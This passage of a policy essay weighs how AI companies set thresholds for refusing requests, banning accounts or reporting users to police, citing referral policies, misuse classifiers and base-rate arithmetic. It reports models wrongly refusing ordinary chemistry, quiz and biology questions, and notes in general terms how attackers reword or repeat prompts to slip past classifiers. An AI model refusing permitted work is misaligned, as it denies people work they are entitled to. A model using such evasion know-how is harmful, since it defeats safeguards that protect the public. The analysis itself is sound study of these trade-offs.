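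The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a false match. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted Apple's hashing software from iPhones and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple planned to catch deliberate false matches by running a second, separate hash on its servers, followed by human review.

Because it required 30 matches, the system would have ignored anyone with 29. It also couldn't have found new abuse images, however many a person had. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in 2022 after critics objected. Their main complaint was that governments could demand that Apple search people's devices for other things, rather than the error rate.

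Companies can't simply copy this rule for conversations. Thirty flagged messages from a novelist working on one murder scene are one piece of evidence. A named target, a recent attempt to get a gun, and threats in separate conversations weeks apart would be much closer to independent, though these could also come from one long piece of fiction. Reviewers should therefore count different kinds of evidence and look for facts that an innocent explanation wouldn't account for.

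### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* set out an earlier version of the company's referral rule in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, reviewers could report someone they considered an imminent threat to others. The April 2026 policy says OpenAI does notify police when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

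Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, had looser published wording in 2025, in policies that cover users' data in general.

| Company | When it may or will tell the authorities | Must the harm be imminent? | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes, but the user needn't have described a plan | Will report |
| Anthropic, 2025 privacy policy | Disclosure is necessary to protect anyone's health or safety, including the user's | Not specified | May disclose |
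| Google, policy on government requests | It reasonably believes it can prevent death or serious physical harm | Not specified, though its examples are emergencies such as bomb threats and school shootings | May disclose |

Anthropic's wording would permit the most reports, since it doesn't require the harm to be serious. But it doesn't show how often the company makes such reports or what its reviewers look for. OpenAI's policy is more useful to users because it describes the steps and the standard. However, the policy keeps the word "imminent" while OpenAI tells reviewers to be flexible about the facts that would normally show imminence, so two reasonable reviewers could disagree about Van Rootselaar's messages.

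### Should the law require a report?

British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). The best argument for a legal duty to report is that reporting mostly benefits people who aren't the company's customers, while the company spends staff time and loses trust. A company left to itself may therefore report too little. A common rule would also keep a town's safety from depending on which chatbot a would-be killer used.

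Supporters can point to California's courts, which since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976 have required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at an AI company has only text, which may be fiction, from one of hundreds of millions of users.

A duty to report could also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, including people whom a calm reply might have steered towards help. If US law made companies search conversations, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and defendants could argue that the Constitution required a warrant for the searches. The child-abuse reporting law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

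That law also punishes only one kind of error. The largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly fail to report, but the law protects them from most lawsuits over the reports they do make. Suppose a similar law covered violence, and a company expected to lose $10 million if it failed to report someone who then attacked. If a wrong report cost it $500 in staff time and goodwill, under the decision rule it would report anyone with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of attacking. If it also had to count $50,000 of harm to the innocent person, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 200.

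In a 2011 paper on money laundering, the economist Előd Takáts modelled banks that face fines for failing to report suspicious transactions. In his model, if the fines are too high, banks report so much that investigators can no longer tell which reports matter, and the authorities learn less than they would with lower fines. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. Stanford researchers found a similar problem with child-abuse reports in 2024. US police told them it was hard to pick out the urgent cases.

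Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, is milder. Chatbot services would have to interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intent to hurt others, and direct the user to human support. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for going to the police, if they have any, according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. That opinion piece argues that this will encourage companies to hand over sensitive conversations that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear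 whether he meant this bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

The worry about over-reporting is reasonable. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits already give companies a strong reason to report more, and nobody has put comparable pressure on them on behalf of people they report wrongly. Guidelines could partly correct this imbalance if they also covered when *not* to report, and if the law protected companies that followed them in good faith from being sued, whether or not they reported.

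A sensible guideline would drop the requirement that a threat be imminent but keep a demanding test of whether it is credible. Reviewers would report a user when the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, gave specific reasons to think the person might kill or seriously injure someone. They would send the full conversation to the police. In less convincing cases, companies can take milder steps, such as ending the chat or offering the user a crisis line, which do little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

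The commission could tell whether such a standard was too loose or too strict only if police recorded what happened after each report. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including the number of referrals by country or any error rate for them.

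## Where should the threshold be set for AI misuse that could cause mass harm?

AI companies also screen for requests that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Such an attack could do far more harm than a shooting, but dangerous users are so rare that nearly every flag will be wrong. A very low threshold can still make sense if the only consequence is that the chatbot refuses to answer. It is much harder to justify if the company bans or reports everyone it flags.

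### From a question to a refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a company report on the model's abilities and risks, describes several layers of screening. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also flags conversations that touch on risky subjects. A slower AI model then compares each response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The classifier can have a low threshold because a false positive there leads only to a second check.

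If an account causes enough concern, OpenAI may review it more closely, sometimes with a person involved. It can then monitor the account, apply stricter refusal settings, invite the user to apply for special access, restrict help with biology or cybersecurity, or ban the account. The company would decide whether to report the user to police under its separate standard for imminent and credible threats.

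Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access. Flagged requests aren't always refused. The software blogger paddo explains in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5's classifier handed some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

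### What have the companies measured?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system. In tests, the system blocked more than 95% of artificial attempts to trick the model, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing power.

The error rate was much higher on expert questions than those averages suggest. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam, but 26% of chemistry questions written to challenge specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while giving the same protection. Much of the problem was therefore the software's limited ability to tell harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

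When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". Users ended up with Opus about 5% of the time, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The US government then used export controls to force the model off the market because of a technique for bypassing its safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier catches dangerous requests in general.

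Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently decided that most of the earlier blocks weren't worth keeping. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the model had greater cyber abilities, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. These classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. According to paddo, the safeguards lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 5.1 points, though the tasks had nothing to do with cyber attacks.

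The next table shows results from two tests of biology requests. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, ran the first on OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. The second, in *BioFirewall* (2026), tested Anthropic's models on a mixture of toxin and harmless sequences. The tests used different material, so results are comparable only within each test.

| Test | Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
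|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| *BioFirewall* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| *BioFirewall* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| *BioFirewall* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | about 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins than Sonnet 5, but it also refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. A better model can therefore avoid many false positives while missing only slightly more threats.

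GPT-6 Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the dangerous requests than its predecessor, and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If only one biology request in a million is dangerous, it would refuse about 220,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it refused, though this looks like a good trade in a test with plenty of dangerous requests.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of one set of dangerous requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Every version with full safeguards blocked all the requests, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed that one of its layers had nearly stopped working.

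### The researchers who get refused

In a small test reported on the personal site seconds0.pages.dev, Fable 5 blocked ordinary quiz questions, including one about which senses detect chemicals. When several AI agents work on a job together, one wrongly blocked request can stop the whole job.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes a molecular biologist asking several models about a method for removing human cells from patient samples, which makes microbes easier to identify by their DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models answered, including freely downloadable ones, and the biologist rated two of those answers above the one from Anthropic's earlier Opus 5. The refusal therefore inconvenienced a legitimate scientist without keeping the information from anyone. This was a single harmless question,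 so it can't establish whether refusing dangerous questions would also fail to keep information from people.

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The Russian outlet Life.ru, citing the New York Times, reports that the company blocked several scientists' accounts but couldn't establish whether they meant any harm (*Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия*, 2026). Even after investigating, then, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the blocks were false positives.

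Both companies run access schemes for legitimate specialists. Anthropic has one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity, and approved organisations can use Mythos. OpenAI offers biology access only to vetted organisations, but individuals can apply for cyber access. One kind of defensive cyber task is to demonstrate that a security flaw is real. OpenAI reports that its cyber scheme raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on such tasks from 2.4% to 92%. Even with this access, the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test that included work outside the scheme's purpose.

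The decision rule supports vetting schemes if they remove most dangerous users, because a flag on a vetted user is then less likely to be right. Refusing a vetted user also does more harm, since these users often need the answer for important work. But students and independent researchers may find it hard to get access, and a qualified scientist at a respectable institution can still be dangerous.

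### One billion conversations

Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 1 million harmless ones, so only about 1 in 10,000 flags would be correct. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same base-rate problem in internet filtering.

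Under the decision rule, acting on every flag makes sense only if failing to act on a dangerous conversation is at least 10,000 times as bad as acting on a harmless one. Whether it is that much worse depends on what the company does in response to a flag.

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that an attack would do $10 billion of harm, and that a dangerous user's chance of carrying one out falls by 1 in 10,000 if the company refuses to answer, 2 in 10,000 if it bans the user, and 10 in 10,000 if it reports them to the police.

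| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Expected harm prevented per dangerous user | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the answer | $5 | $1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Ban the account | $1,000 | $2 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Report to the police | $50,000 | $10 million | 1 in 200 |

A 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse is high enough to justify refusing a request but far too low to justify banning or reporting the user. Refusing all the flagged requests would cost innocent users about $5 million and prevent about $99 million of expected harm. Reporting everyone who sent them would cost innocent people about $50 billion and prevent about $1 billion of expected harm.

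The company can't use the same threshold for refusing a request, banning a user and reporting them to the police. With a threshold high enough for police reports, it would answer many dangerous questions. If it reported everyone flagged at a threshold low enough for refusals, police would receive a million useless reports. The company therefore needs more evidence for a ban or report than for a refusal, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's behaviour over several weeks. Reading a million conversations for five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 50 people. A large AI company could afford that, but strangers would be reading a million innocent users' messages.

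If 95% of the dangerous users could get equally good help elsewhere, refusing a dangerous user would prevent an expected $50,000 of harm instead of $1 million. Refusing every flagged request would then cost slightly more than it saved.

### Which lessons carry over from the state?

The failures in policing, welfare and border control suggest five rules. Whoever sets the threshold should record the relative weight they gave to false flags and missed cases, publish error rates at each threshold, and log and justify any changes. They should be independent of anyone who gains from more or fewer flags, and people should be able to appeal.

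A company can record a cost ratio as easily as a police force can, provided it records one for each type of response to suspected misuse. Anthropic has said that it prefers to err on the side of caution, but that could mean a ratio of 100 or 100,000. Writing down a number, or at least a range, would let outsiders check whether later decisions were consistent with it. It would also force the company to consider the harm to users separately from its own loss of revenue.

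Anthropic's decisions about when a more capable model needs stronger protections have a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what test result would have triggered the next biology threshold. He agrees that the latest model didn't reach it, but without a stated cut-off, nobody can check the decision against a standard set in advance.

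Companies can publish much better figures on wrongful refusals than on missed dangers. Specialists could check a random sample of blocked conversations, and the company could report the false positive rate separately for chemists, virologists, security researchers and everyone else. It could also replay harmless conversations at several thresholds to show how many each would block. Misses are harder to measure, because the company has to rely on artificial test cases. Detailed results could show attackers where the safeguards are weakest, so outside testers should see them in confidence while the public gets broader totals.

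Published rates need precise definitions too. *BioFirewall* measured a true positive rate about ten times as high when it counted refusals as correct detections of danger as when it left them out, but a model can refuse to discuss toxins without having recognised one.

AI companies already do fairly well at logging major changes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed adjusting GPT-6.2's refusal settings for high-risk requests after the model became easier to trick. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on its updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and on changes to its review process. British police chiefs were much less open about restoring their lower threshold for mugshot searches. But users of AI models still notice changes they can't explain. bede.im complains that Claude's sensitivity fluctuated even within the same model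 release. A public log of classifier updates would show whether Anthropic had changed a setting or the classifier was just inconsistent.

Separating the decider from the beneficiary is the hardest rule for a private company to follow. The company loses customers if it refuses too much, and it may face lawsuits or government action if it refuses too little. These pressures could balance each other, but not necessarily at the right point. One of Fable 5's classifiers also covers the development of advanced AI models. That restriction may have good safety reasons, but it also hampers Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic could benefit from some false positives.

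Independent testing helps, as the fix to GPT-6.2 shows. But OpenAI decided when SecureBio got access, which versions it tested and how to respond to the results. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. A regulator could instead set limits on errors and require testing before release. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five scientists' cases and that no legal guardrails cover such use.

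Appeals are easy to provide for refusals if users know they have been refused. The refusal message could offer a second review or a link to the access scheme. If the software silently substitutes a weaker model, the user may blame the model and never appeal. Someone who loses an account needs a person to reconsider the decision, because they can't just rephrase the question. Appeals are hardest to provide for police reports, since warning a dangerous user could defeat the purpose. A second person should approve these reports before they are sent, and the company should tell the user afterwards if that is safe.

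### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbot users can reword their messages to stay below a classifier's threshold more easily than people can change their faces to stay below a police force's match threshold. A catch rate measured in the laboratory may therefore fall once attackers adapt, even if the company leaves the threshold alone. The company has to keep testing and updating its classifiers, and an annual review, which might suit a border gate, would be too slow.

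An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a classifier independently caught 99% of attempts, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. They would also trigger about 99 flags, which is a good reason to look at accounts as well as individual messages. But a virologist doing ordinary work might trigger just as many, so the number of flags alone can't distinguish the attacker from the virologist.

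Real cases are too rare for a company to measure how many its classifier misses. Even if it tested the classifier on 300 genuine attackers' conversations and caught them all, it could only be fairly confident that the miss rate was below 1%, and nobody has that many such conversations. In the billion-conversation example, the one the classifier missed would be among about 999 million that it didn't flag. The EU can test its border system on travellers whose identities it knows, but an AI company usually doesn't know its users' intentions, even after an investigation.

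The estimate of harm is speculative too. Suppose the company adds a second check that keeps 90% of the dangerous flags but only 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave about 89 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, so each flag would have about a 1 in 113 chance of being right. That is enough to justify a police report under the invented figures above. But if a report lowered the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, a flag would need about a 1 in 21 chance of being right to justify one. Nobody can measure how much a report lowers the chance of an attack, yet that figure would determine whether the company should report 10,000 innocent people to the police.

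Like a second human reviewer, a second classifier would help less if it wrongly flagged the same harmless questions as the first. To make shared mistakes less likely, OpenAI trains its model to refuse biology requests in a separate process from training its classifiers.

A mistaken refusal also does much less harm than an arrest or a halted benefit payment, because the user can usually rephrase the question, use another product or ask a colleague. This justifies a far lower threshold than police should use, and simpler procedures for each case. The combined harm from mistaken refusals still matters, since a classifier that repeatedly blocks the same laboratory could delay research that protects people.

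### Do extreme stakes justify a very low threshold?

The case for a very low threshold is that one successful attack could kill more people than millions of refusals could harm. Mowshowitz adds a practical argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable to the public without strict safeguards, so users who are sometimes diverted to Opus are still better off than if they had to use Opus all the time. He understands why Anthropic prioritizes avoiding missed threats, but wants it to reduce the diversions to 1% and then 0.1%.

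This is a strong argument for tolerating refusals while the classifiers improve. It is weaker if the company could have released the model with more accurate safeguards, and it doesn't apply when the company adds stricter settings to a product people already rely on.

Extreme stakes can also make the rule recommend too many reports. Suppose the attack in the example would do $10 trillion of harm instead of $10 billion. The chance of danger needed for a police report would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000, and the rule would recommend reporting all 1 million innocent people the classifier flagged. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the general problem. An unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the payment is, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the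 wallet look worthwhile.

One reply is that police couldn't properly investigate a million reports, so each report would have far less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack.

Mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. Biology that could help someone start an epidemic could also help a scientist stop one, and the skills used to break into a hospital's network can also protect it. If refusals delayed a vaccine by even a day during a pandemic, each one could cost far more than $5. Researchers who give up on a closely monitored model may also switch to an unmonitored one, which bede.im's comparison suggests would be easy for harmless work.

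There is still a case for a low refusal threshold on the few subjects where an answer could contribute directly to mass deaths, but these objections count against using the same threshold for whole fields such as virology, or for bans and police reports. Before banning a user or reporting them to the police, the company should require evidence about that particular user, however terrible the attack it fears.
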